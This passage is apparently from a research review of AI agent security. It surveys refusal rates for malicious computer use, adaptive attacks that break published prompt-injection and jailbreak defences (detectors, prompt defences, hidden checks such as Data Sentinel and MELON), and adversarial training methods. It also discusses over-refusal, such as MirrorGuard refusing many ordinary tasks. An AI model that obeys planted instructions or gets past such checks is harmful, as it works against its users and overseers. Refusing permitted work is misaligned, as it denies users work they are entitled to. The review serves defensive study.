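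| Model | System card | Malicious computer use refused | Malicious coding refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 85.71% | 90.3% |
| Opus 5 | September | 93.75% | 83.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | September | 84.68% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5 | September | 85.71% | 90.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | June | 81.70% | 95.24% |
| Mythos Preview | June | 93.75% | 96.21% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | June | 84.82% | 76.60% |

Anthropic switched off its production safeguards for both tests, so finished products may block more attacks. It has since released Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews that model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

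Models that refused more often in computer use did not always refuse more often in coding. Opus 5 refused more of the computer use tasks than Mythos 5.1 but fewer of the coding requests. Opus 4.8 had the lowest refusal rate in computer use and the second highest in coding. The two sets of tasks differ in both subject and tools, and either difference could be the reason.

Refusals matter because the models can do serious harm without them. In a simulated campaign to discourage voting, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safety training met 73.3% of the 70 success criteria. Anthropic reports that the ordinary versions almost always refused such campaigns from the first turn.

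The computer use figures cover only harmful tasks, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The coding test also checks for over-refusal, using 61 sensitive but permitted requests, of which Mythos 5.1 completed 98.4%.

Anthropic does not describe rewording refused requests or making repeated attempts in its tests of malicious computer use, although the June card covers adaptive attackers for prompt injection. Anthropic does test persistence in chat. Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of single harmful requests about elections, but handled only 90% of longer conversations about elections appropriately. The two test sets contain different cases, so the drop is only weak evidence of how much persistence helps an attacker.

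A refusal rate measured without repeated attempts is weak evidence of how often a persistent user would succeed. Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse 14.29% of the 112 computer use tasks, or 16 tasks. That result is compatible with two very different outcomes for a user who asks ten times. If the model always refuses the other 96 tasks, the extra attempts gain the user nothing. If each attempt at any task has an independent 14.29% chance of getting past refusal, the user would succeed at least once on 79% of tasks.

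The coding test ran each of its 61 requests ten times, but Anthropic published only the average. Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse in about 59 of the 610 runs, and those failures could come from as few as six requests or as many as 59. Counting the requests that succeeded at least once would give the actual number and require no new tests.

### From chat to action

There is much less evidence on misuse than on injection. Several groups have tested working agents on desktops, websites and phones against an attacker who revises the planted text. Among the misuse tests, AgentHazard, RiOSWorld and Anthropic's computer use test give fixed requests to agents that can act, while Franco's attacker revises its requests but targets a system that only writes text. None of these misuse tests measures how often a user who learns from refusals could get an agent that operates a graphical interface to do harmful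 work. The adaptive jailbreaks that Nasr and colleagues ran against published defences do not measure this either.

The available figures don't support ranking agents by how well their models resist jailbreaks in chat. Franco's attacks succeeded three times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, yet the Mythos versions of the two models refused the same share of Anthropic's computer use tasks. These results don't contradict each other, because only one of the tests used disguised requests, but neither can be used to predict the other.

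Agents may be vulnerable to fixed attacks even though fixed templates fail in chat. AgentHazard's fixed cases succeeded 20% to 90% of the time, but they ran on different and mostly weaker models, so they don't show that Claude agents are vulnerable.

An agent may be harder or easier to misuse than the chat model inside it. A long task gives the model many chances to refuse. If an agent needs 20 actions and has an independent 5% chance of refusing at each one, it will finish only 36% of the time. But if the user divides the task into steps that each look ordinary, the chance of refusal at each step may be close to zero. A late refusal is also less useful from an agent, which may already have deleted files or sent messages.

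## Published defences tested again by adaptive attackers

Developers can try to make an agent harder to manipulate by adding instructions to its prompt, training its model further or putting a detector in front of it. Researchers have published many such defences, mostly reporting that fixed attacks rarely succeeded against them. In 2025 two groups attacked some of these defences again, using methods that could adapt to each one.

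*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The 100 test cases came from InjecAgent, a set of simulated tasks for agents that call software functions. In half the cases the attacker wants to cause direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and in the other half to steal data. The attacker had white-box access to the agent and the defence, and used it to compute a string of text that made the agent more likely to obey the injection. Without any defence, the plain injections succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 50% of cases against each of the eight defences on Vicuna and each of the six that could be used with Llama.

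The larger study, by Nasr and colleagues, appeared in October 2025 and then at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked ten defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. They used four kinds of attacker, which all propose an attack, score the result and use the best attempts to write the next ones:

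- The gradient attacker computes which changes to the text would help most. It needs the model's weights, and the researchers used it on only one defence because such methods are still unreliable on text.
- The reinforcement learning attacker is a language model without safety training. It had 32 sessions of five rounds on each case, and training adjusted its weights to favour whatever scored well.
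- The search attacker uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts, which another model grades from 1 to 10. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
- The human attackers were the participants in an online contest.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers different levels of access, ranging from the model's weights to only its final output. They also allowed a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing power it would take. They checked the successes by hand, since an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring. In one test, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence.

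### Instructions in the prompt

Spotlighting marks which parts of the text are trusted, for instance with special delimiters, and tells the model to treat them differently. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. On AgentDojo, the fixed attack succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while the search attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time.

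These headline figures overstate how well the defences worked against fixed attacks. The 1% attack success rate is for Spotlighting on a model already trained to resist injections, where the rate was 5% without Spotlighting. On an ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. The table gives results for this model and GPT-5 Mini on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, including results for the detectors and MELON, a defence with a hidden check. The last column shows how many of the user's tasks the agent completed without an attack.

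| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
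| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The first row is the fairest baseline for the search attack, since the same attacker had the same budget and faced no defence. Against Gemini, neither prompt defence made much difference. Successful searches typically needed 14 queries with either defence and 13 with no defence.

Spotlighting lowered the adaptive attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which doesn't quite support Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompt defences add no robustness. With 80 scenarios, such a large drop is unlikely to be due to the choice of scenarios alone, although the search also varies a lot from run to run. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so testing with that attack could not have shown any benefit. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they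 didn't try it.

The third prompt defence, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks. Its designers used gradients to find text that, when added to the prompt, makes the model refuse known attacks. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the reinforcement learning attacker still succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attacker 96%.

### Training on known attacks

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, describe a way of training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The developer puts such text in a separate, labelled message. For each training example, a program takes a request with some accompanying data and plants an unrelated instruction in the data. The original model then writes two answers, a good one to the user's request (y_w) and a bad one to the planted instruction (y_l). Training minimises a standard loss called DPO:

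−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)])

Here x is the input with the planted instruction, π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the trained model close to the original. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one.

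An earlier version, SecAlign, always planted the instruction at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's. Placing about half of the planted instructions at the beginning raised task completion on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 84.5%. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against the resulting 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.7% against the original Llama model.

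The search attacker of Nasr and colleagues succeeded against the same model in 96% of scenarios. The training slowed the attacker, which typically needed 37 queries to succeed, compared with 14 against the original model. An attacker that trains its own model can need far fewer attempts. *PISmith* (2026) describes one that beat the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version on the first try 87% of the time, averaged over 13 benchmarks, and within ten tries every time. Several other adaptive methods averaged 11% to 21% on the first try. In the current version of their paper, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues agree that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

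The two other trained defences did no better. StruQ trains a model to recognise reserved markers that separate instructions from data. The reinforcement learning attacker made the model print a chosen phrase in every case. Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks by training the model to divert the internal activity that normally leads to a harmful answer, so that the answer becomes incoherent. The same attacker succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests. In the smaller study, training the Vicuna agent on attacks that it had already resisted reduced the success rate of plain injections from 56% to 12%, but the adaptive attack raised the rate back above 50%.

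Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when it generated new attacks against the model while the model was learning.

### Detectors

A detector scans incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks, and Model Armor is a commercial product from Google. The search attacker could see each detector's verdict and confidence score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the attacker succeeded in 71% of scenarios against PIGuard and in 90% to 94% against the other three.

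PIGuard did better, but the agent completed only 39% of the user's tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. A detector that blocks so much harmless text will also stop some attacks by accident. PromptGuard left the agent almost as useful as before but stopped few attacks, even non-adaptive ones.

Zhan and colleagues show how much an attacker gains by adapting to a defence. Their copy of the Protect AI detector caught 61% of plain injections. After they optimised the text against both the agent and the detector, it caught 1% on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. They also tested a filter that flags improbable text, such as the gibberish that gradient methods tend to produce. On the Llama agent, gradient attacks succeeded in 22% of cases when they were designed without regard to the filter and in 61% when they were designed to pass it. For a defence that paraphrases incoming text,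 the corresponding rates were 8% and 54%. The filter and paraphrasing tests compared machine-optimised attacks with each other, so most of the difference must come from adapting the attack to the defence.

### Hidden checks

Two of the twelve defences depend on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret key and an instruction to repeat it while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text probably contains an instruction that distracted it. The reinforcement learning attacker had to pass this check and make the main model do a different task from the one the user requested, for example detecting spam instead of judging whether a text was positive or negative. It passed the check every time, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

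MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same function call in both runs, the call must have come from the content it read, not from the user. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios without being told about MELON, and in 95% with a full description of it. Keeping the method secret therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points, but an attacker could learn the method from the published paper.

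Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, another automated attacker, on the defences MELON, PIGuard and Spotlighting. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate the most, but none of the three reduced the number of different attack methods that worked.

### The human contest

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. Each of the 40 challenges used one AgentDojo scenario and one model, with or without a defence. Participants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and could try again immediately. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), so participants had reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

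The researchers report that at least one participant beat each challenge. Attacks succeeded 265 times against Spotlighting, 178 times against prompt sandwiching and 69 times against MELON. However, the published success rate for GPT-5 in one travel scenario is 0.0%, both with and without the Protect AI detector. If someone beat those two challenges, fewer than one in 2,000 submissions succeeded, because a higher rate would not round to 0.0%.

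The success rates per submission are weak evidence of how well the defences work. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. The detector is very unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack, so the difference probably arose because different people attempted the two challenges, or because some participants kept resubmitting shorter versions of a working attack.

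Together, the humans succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attacker attempted, while the search attacker succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it pools up to several hundred people per scenario but counts only one run of the search attacker. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search attacker, and the other two did worse than the search attacker. The contest therefore shows that a large crowd can find attacks that one automated search misses, but not that a typical expert would beat the search.

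### How far these results apply

These agents all called software functions rather than working through a screen. A developer can label or filter the text from those functions piece by piece, so most of the defences would need changes before they could protect a computer use agent.

The models were also small or are now old, and the choice of model mattered at least as much as the defence. GPT-5 Mini with no defence resisted the search about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found a similar gap between models with a different search method. That method succeeded against the full GPT-5 in about 30% of 80 AgentDojo task pairs when it had four independent attempts, and did far better against small open models. Attacks optimised on the small models did not transfer to GPT-5. The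 paper also confirmed that searching with a language model works better than using gradients, with success rates of 45.2% and 24.1% respectively on Qwen3-4B.

Both 2025 studies mostly tested one defence at a time, although real products often combine several. Nasr and colleagues did pair Meta-SecAlign with the detectors and other add-ons. When PIGuard was added, the search attack succeeded in 64% of scenarios against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 61% against the original Llama model, so Meta-SecAlign did no better. However, the typical number of queries before a success about doubled, from 45 with Llama to 93 with Meta-SecAlign, which could matter if someone is watching for repeated attempts.

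The twelve results can't be ranked against each other because the researchers followed each defence's original evaluation where they could. A 98% success rate on harmful chat requests and a 71% rate on office tasks, for example, measure different things. In a later study, He and colleagues ran the same tests on seven of the defences, using two small models. Their attacks included a search set up like that of Nasr and colleagues. The average gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was much smaller on both models than in the earlier study, and only 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. But defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign, still failed in up to half of the adaptive cases.

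### Stronger defences and stronger attackers

The best answer to the 2025 results so far is adversarial training that generates attacks against the model as it learns. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) make up to 240 attack attempts on each training example and train on the strongest attack they find. They also correct a flaw in the DPO loss, whose π₀ terms keep the new model close to the original's behaviour on injected text, which is the behaviour that needs to change. SecPO replaces π₀(y|x) with π₀(y|x_clean), the original model's probability of giving the same answer without the injection, so the new model stays close to the original's behaviour on text without injections.

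After Qwen3.6-27B received this training, the search attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 8.8% of AgentDojo scenarios within 800 attempts, compared with 78.8% after Meta-SecAlign's training. The strongest of three adaptive attacks had a success rate of 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. The model did its ordinary work about as well as before. The designers ran these tests on their own defence, a practice Tramèr and colleagues found unreliable for image classifiers, but one of the designers, Chawin Sitawarin, had built the search attack for the 2025 study.

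RETA, by He and colleagues, trains a model to reason before each action about whether that action serves the user's task. The training attacks come from a program rewarded for variety as well as success. Six adaptive attacks had average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on two small models, and none reached 10%. These tests seem to have used only 40 cases per attack, so even three successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 20%.

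Attackers have improved as well. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 AI agents that share notes while they look for a working injection. The goal in each of their 100 scenarios is a harmless function call unrelated to the user's task, so a model can't pass the test by recognising harm. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 79% of scenarios when Gemini 3.6 Flash ran the attack, but in only 31% when the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon did, both with 150 attempts. Argon was also the most resistant target. Weaker Gemini models never succeeded against it within 150 attempts when its reasoning was hidden. Argon's attacks on itself succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within the full 320. The researchers had switched off Google's external safeguards, so the finished product may do better. SecPO and RETA both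 came out before this attack, and their low rates apply only to the weaker attackers of their time.

Some defences don't rely on the model's judgment. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. Over hundreds of rounds, an adaptive attacker broke every one that relied on the model to protect itself. When ordinary program code checked each answer before the user saw it, no secrets got through in 15,000 attacks. But the defender in that test knew exactly which secrets to look for, and no such list exists for all the harmful things an agent might do with a mouse and keyboard.

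CaMeL and similar systems have the model plan its function calls before it reads any untrusted content, so that the content can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because attacks would fail by design in most of their scenarios. The approach suits only some tasks. For example, an agent that has to install a program by following directions in a forum thread can't plan its steps before reading the thread. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for attacking CaMeL and other systems that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker would know the restrictions and could also target the person who approves exceptions. According to the paper, it is still unknown whether such defences would withstand a strong attack of this kind.

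## Safety prompts and agent-specific fine-tuning in computer use agents

Developers can apply safety prompts and fine-tuning on agent tasks directly to computer use agents. Prompts take very little effort to try, and several groups have measured their effect on these agents. The results, all against fixed attacks, range from no effect to an average reduction of almost two thirds.

### OS-BLIND: harm from harmless requests

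*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 handmade tasks on OSWorld's virtual desktop. The user's request looks harmless in every task. In 159 tasks, the environment already contains the danger, such as a phishing page, a scam email or a pop-up. In the other 141, the agent causes harm through the work itself, for example by forwarding a document that contains passwords.

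Each agent attempted each task three times, and a task counted as harmful if any run ended in harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73.0% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 in 48.0%. The six open models all exceeded 90% and never explicitly refused. Opus 4.5 caused harm in all three runs on 89 tasks, or 29.7%, so its average rate per run was between 29.7% and 48.0%. When the researchers rewrote the requests to be openly malicious, the share of harmful tasks fell substantially because the Claude models recognised and refused many of the requests.

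To test defences, Ding and colleagues randomly chose 50 of the 89 tasks that Opus 4.5 always failed and added a prompt that required the agent to identify and refuse harmful actions. With this prompt, Opus 4.5 did harm in 50% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.5 in 84%, but the prompt barely affected two open models, EvoCUA-8B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

Opus 4.5 started at 100% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. Chance probably explains little of its fall to 50%, since a task that fails in all three runs will rarely go three more without a failure. The open models' results on the full set of 300 tasks are similar to those on the subset. With the prompt, EvoCUA-8B's rate went from 94.0% to 94.7%, and UI-TARS's went from 95.0% to 92.0%.

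The researchers also tested the two open models with MirrorGuard, a safeguard that checks the screen and the agent's written reasoning at every step and rewrites the reasoning when it detects a risk. On the 50 tasks, it lowered the harmful share from 96% to 70% for UI-TARS and from 100% to 24% for EvoCUA-8B, far more than the prompt did. But MirrorGuard also refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks. With so few tasks, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from 32% to 63%, and even 32% would make an agent too unreliable for most work. MirrorGuard needs access to the model's raw reasoning, so outsiders can't use it with Claude.

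### Safety prompts against planted instructions

Liao and colleagues tested a prompt that warns the agent about planted instructions in web content and tells it to keep to the user's objective. They tested it on 50 RedTeamCUA examples where attacks had succeeded most often. The prompt cut the attack success rate by nearly half, but the rate was still around 50% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Operator with a user who approves everything. Cao and colleagues added a defensive prompt to four agents on all five VPI-Bench sites. Attack success fell for some combinations of agent and site and rose for others, with no significant effect overall.

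*MMA-SafetyBench* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reductions, in tests of nine models on 1,083 cases. In the 209 desktop cases, the model sees a screenshot with a fake system dialog and gives the point where it would click. An attack succeeds if that point is on the malicious button, so the test measures intended clicks, not actual damage. The safety prompt told the model to refuse malicious or illegal activity and gave this rule priority over later instructions. It lowered the attack success rate, averaged over all models and five kinds of task, from 55.20% to 19.54%.

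| Study | Agent | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, 50 tasks | EvoCUA-8B | 100% | 100% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 96% | 90% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 84% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Liao and colleagues, 50 examples | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | about 50% |
| | Operator, user approves everything | 94% | about 50% |
| Cui and colleagues, 209 desktop cases | GPT-5 | 75.1% | 29.2% |
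| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 17.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 73.7% | 20.1% |
| | GLM-4.6V | 84.7% | 46.9% |

The starting rates in the last four rows are high partly because the default desktop prompt told the agent to trust on-screen prompts and not to wait for a person to check. Cui and colleagues therefore also tried a neutral prompt that left out this advice and warned the agent not to put alerts and pop-ups above the user's task. On the desktop cases, the neutral prompt lowered the average rate across the nine models only from 63.7% to 59.2%, while the safety prompt lowered it to 30.1%.

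Oddly, a general instruction to refuse wrongdoing worked much better than a specific warning about pop-ups. Perhaps it made the models refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. The main results don't include task completion rates with the safety prompt, so they can't rule this out.

Differences between models may explain some of the disagreement between studies. On OS-BLIND, the safety prompt helped Opus 4.5 the most, although it already refused most often, and did almost nothing for models that never refuse. A prompt may only be able to bring out caution that the model learned in training. But Opus 4.5 is also the most capable of the four, so this comparison can't separate the effect of safety training from that of general ability.

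The choice of model alone can't explain the difference, because Liao et al. and Cao et al. both tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got different results. Their prompts and attacks also differed. Liao et al. used only the examples with the highest attack success rates, so some of the fall in those rates might have happened in a rerun without the safety prompt. Saban's comparison of prompts doesn't show whether the prompt matters, because every attack failed.

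The user's wording can have as much effect as a safety prompt. Liao and colleagues compared vague requests with detailed ones that mentioned, for example, which command-line tool to use. Detailed requests lowered the attack success rate from 41.4% to 21.1% for Operator when the user approved everything, and from 47.5% to 38.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but hardly changed it for GPT-4o. When the user asked the agent only to find the information and not to act on it, the rate was zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.4% for Operator. OpenAI likewise advises users of its Atlas browser to give the agent specific, well-scoped tasks.

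### Most refusals come in the first steps

Ding and colleagues recorded the step at which each agent first refused. The Claude models' refusals almost always came at the first step, whether the request was harmless or openly malicious. Refusals after the fifth step were extremely rare. With MirrorGuard, many refusals came at the second and third steps, because it checks for risk again at each step. Ding and colleagues conclude that safety training acts mainly when the model first receives the task, and that the model rarely reconsiders once it has started work.

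The timing alone is weak evidence for this. A model that detects the danger immediately refuses at the first step, so it continues only the tasks where it missed the danger. Opus 4.5 also showed some caution later on. It often opened scripts attached to emails before running them, and detected when the code would steal data. VPI-Bench offers a partial check, because Cao and colleagues varied whether the attack appeared on the agent's first screen or a later one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to the late attacks, as the theory predicts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable to the early ones.

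Better evidence comes from systems that divide the work between two models. A planner breaks the user's request into subtasks, and an operator carries them out on the screen. When one such system, CoAct-1, used GPT-5 as the planner and Sonnet 4.5 as the operator, the harmful share on OS-BLIND was 92.7%, compared with 73.0% for Sonnet 4.5 alone. The share was still about 91% with Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, so GPT-5 was not the main cause of the increase. Part of the increase may come from the step limit, which was 25 for CoAct-1 and 15 for Sonnet 4.5 alone.

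The researchers then took 43 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 had refused when working alone but carried out as an operator. They gave the model, again working alone, either the user's original request or the planner's full list of subtasks. It did harm in 27.9% of the tasks with the original request and in 79.1% with the list. This gap overstates the usual effect, because the researchers chose tasks on which the subtasks had already led to harm. But the tasks and the model were the same in both conditions, so the wording of the instructions must have caused much of the difference.

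The planner was more likely to detect the danger when subtasks were larger. Of 80 tasks, it refused five when each subtask was limited to two steps and 15 when a single subtask covered the whole job. The operator refused only one or two tasks at any setting. A safety prompt in such a system therefore probably belongs with the planner, which still has the user's request, although none of these studies tested that.

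### Training on collected attacks

The simplest kind of fine-tuning uses a set of attacks prepared before training starts. SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, work this way, and in the 2025 retest an adaptive attacker broke Meta-SecAlign in nearly every scenario. Liao and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign as a computer use agent, giving it the accessibility tree because it reads only text. On the 50 high-risk examples, it attempted the attacker's goal in 52% and completed it in 32%. With no attack, it completed only 68% of the users' tasks. These results show that training on text conversations left a large weakness in computer use, but not how much the training helped, because Liao and colleagues did not run the original Llama model for comparison.

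Anthropic trains Claude on injections in a setting closer to real use, placing them in simulated web content during reinforcement learning. Claude receives a reward for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when they look official or urgent. Anthropic described this method when it announced Opus 4.5 but did not say whether the injections changed as the model improved. Its published attack success rates compare successive models that also differ in many other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of this training. Opus 4.5 did better than its predecessors in Anthropic's browser test but had the highest attack success rate in RedTeamCUA's start-to-finish runs. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the browser result doesn't carry over to every desktop task.

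### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

In December 2025, OpenAI described an update loop for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning searches for injections that make the agent carry out long harmful tasks, some with tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI trains an updated agent against each new class of attack the model finds, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. The company also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. If outside attackers use a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and run it through the same loop.

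One round of this process had just produced a new version of the agent, which OpenAI released to all Atlas users. The announcement gave no success rates before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. A simple before-and-after test of the product couldn't have isolated the effect of training either, because OpenAI changed the model and the surrounding safeguards together.

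*GPT-Red*, OpenAI's July 2026 paper, describes a much larger version in which the attacker and defenders learn at the same time. In each round, the attacker gets a task, a harmful goal and one place where it may alter the content, such as an advertisement or a comment on a screenshot. It tests drafts against a defender, then submits a final attack. An attack that breaks the rules of the threat model earns no reward. Otherwise, the attacker earns a reward for causing the harm, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Both models then update. OpenAI used many different defenders because an attacker trained against only one often settled on a narrow set of tricks.

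In a controlled experiment, OpenAI trained some defenders against attackers with fixed weights and another against an attacker that kept training. The defender that faced the improving attacker became robust fastest and ended up the most robust. This is good evidence for training the attacker alongside the defender, but the experiment used text tasks with conflicting instructions and did not involve screens.

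*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan et al., 2026) applies the idea to a small web agent, built on Qwen3.5-4B, that fills in forms on pages another model simulates as text. In the first stage of training, a task-writing model earns rewards for tasks that the agent solves about half the time, which keeps the difficulty useful for training. In the second stage, an attacker may insert one notice into each run. The researchers take a run that succeeded without an attack, replay it up to the point of insertion, and reward the attacker only if the run now fails. This way, the attacker gets no credit for the agent's ordinary mistakes.

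| Version of the agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Under three attackers from training | Under an unfamiliar attacker, Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.9% | 48.1% | 23.0% |
| After both stages | 81.3% | 57.5% | 30.7% |

The gain against an unfamiliar attacker is encouraging, but the trained agent still failed more than two thirds of its tasks under that attacker. Much of the improvement also came from practice at ordinary tasks. After the first stage, before any training against attackers, the agent completed about 54.3% of tasks under the three attackers. The second stage alone would have reached about 57.0%, so the benefits of the two stages overlap heavily. Hashmi and colleagues measured only whether the agent finished the user's task, not whether it did what the attacker wanted. Some failures may have been unavoidable, because the simulator can remove a button that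 the task needs when it adds the notice.

### Training on paired safe and risky tasks

An agent trained only to complete tasks has no examples of when to stop. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces SCOPE-Gen, a program that generates ordinary desktop tasks and then makes a risky version of each. One language model writes the task, another sets up the files, and a third writes a script to check the result. A fourth produces a correct outcome and several nearly correct ones. The program keeps a task only if the script gives no credit to the starting state, full credit to the correct outcome, and less than full credit to every nearly correct one.

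To make the risky twin, SCOPE-Gen adds a hazard that the agent can avoid, such as a pop-up, a phishing page or a malicious note in a file. The user's goal and the script stay the same. A separate check looks for forbidden actions after every step, so the agent can't do something harmful and then hide it by restoring the file. The score for a run is

r = r_c × r_s,

where r_c, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the task the agent completed, and r_s is 1 if it never triggered the hazard and 0 if it ever did. An agent that refuses a task it could have done safely scores nothing, and so does one that finishes by unsafe means.

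The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 2,199 successful runs of ordinary tasks, 460 runs that avoided a hazard and finished the job, and 81 refusals. The refusals covered openly harmful requests and tasks with no safe way to finish. In the final stage, they used reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks only. The table shows the share of OSWorld tasks that each version completed and the share of OS-BLIND tasks in which it did no harm.

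| Training | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND tasks without harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazard avoidance | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three kinds, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

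The 81 refusals, about 3% of the data, account for nearly all of the safety gain. The later training on ordinary tasks could have undone this gain, but the share of tasks without harm fell by only two points. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.9% of the OSWorld tasks and avoided harm in 27.0% of the OS-BLIND tasks. OSWorld has only about 360 tasks, so differences of one or two points between the versions' OSWorld scores could be due to chance.

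As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, OS-BLIND counts refusals, safe completions and accidental failures all as no harm. It therefore can't show whether the trained agent finds safe ways to finish its work. The refusal examples may simply have taught the agent to stop more often. A better test would be the share of new risky twins that the agent completes safely, because most of the safety data was meant to teach that.

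Phishing pages and pop-ups make up 114 of OS-BLIND's 300 tasks, and both were also among the hazards in this agent's training. The overlap probably explains little of the gain, since the hazard runs alone raised the score by only about six points. But the experiment doesn't show how the agent would handle unfamiliar hazards or an attacker who adapts to it.

### Refusing too much

When extra refusals replaced the hazard runs, SCOPE's agent avoided harm about as often, but its OSWorld completion rate was 6.5 percentage points lower. MirrorGuard reduced task completion by much more. Both defences therefore look better on a test that measures only harm than on one that also measures task completion.

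Over-refusal can also distort comparisons of defences under attack. Suppose a defence makes an agent refuse 40% of all tasks at random and does nothing else. An attack that succeeded in 60% of scenarios would then succeed in 36%, which looks like a large security improvement. Testers should measure task completion without an attack and also report refusals separately from failed attempts, because a user can rephrase a refused request but may not notice a task the agent did badly.

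How an agent should respond to a hazard depends on whether it can still finish the task safely. An agent that encounters a phishing copy of a bank's website can go to the real site and carry on. If the user asks it to run a program that turns out to be malicious, it should stop and explain. Anthropic's training rewards agents for refusing to follow planted instructions, which they can do and still finish the user's task. If a prompt only tells the agent to refuse anything harmful, the agent may abandon the whole task even when it could finish safely.

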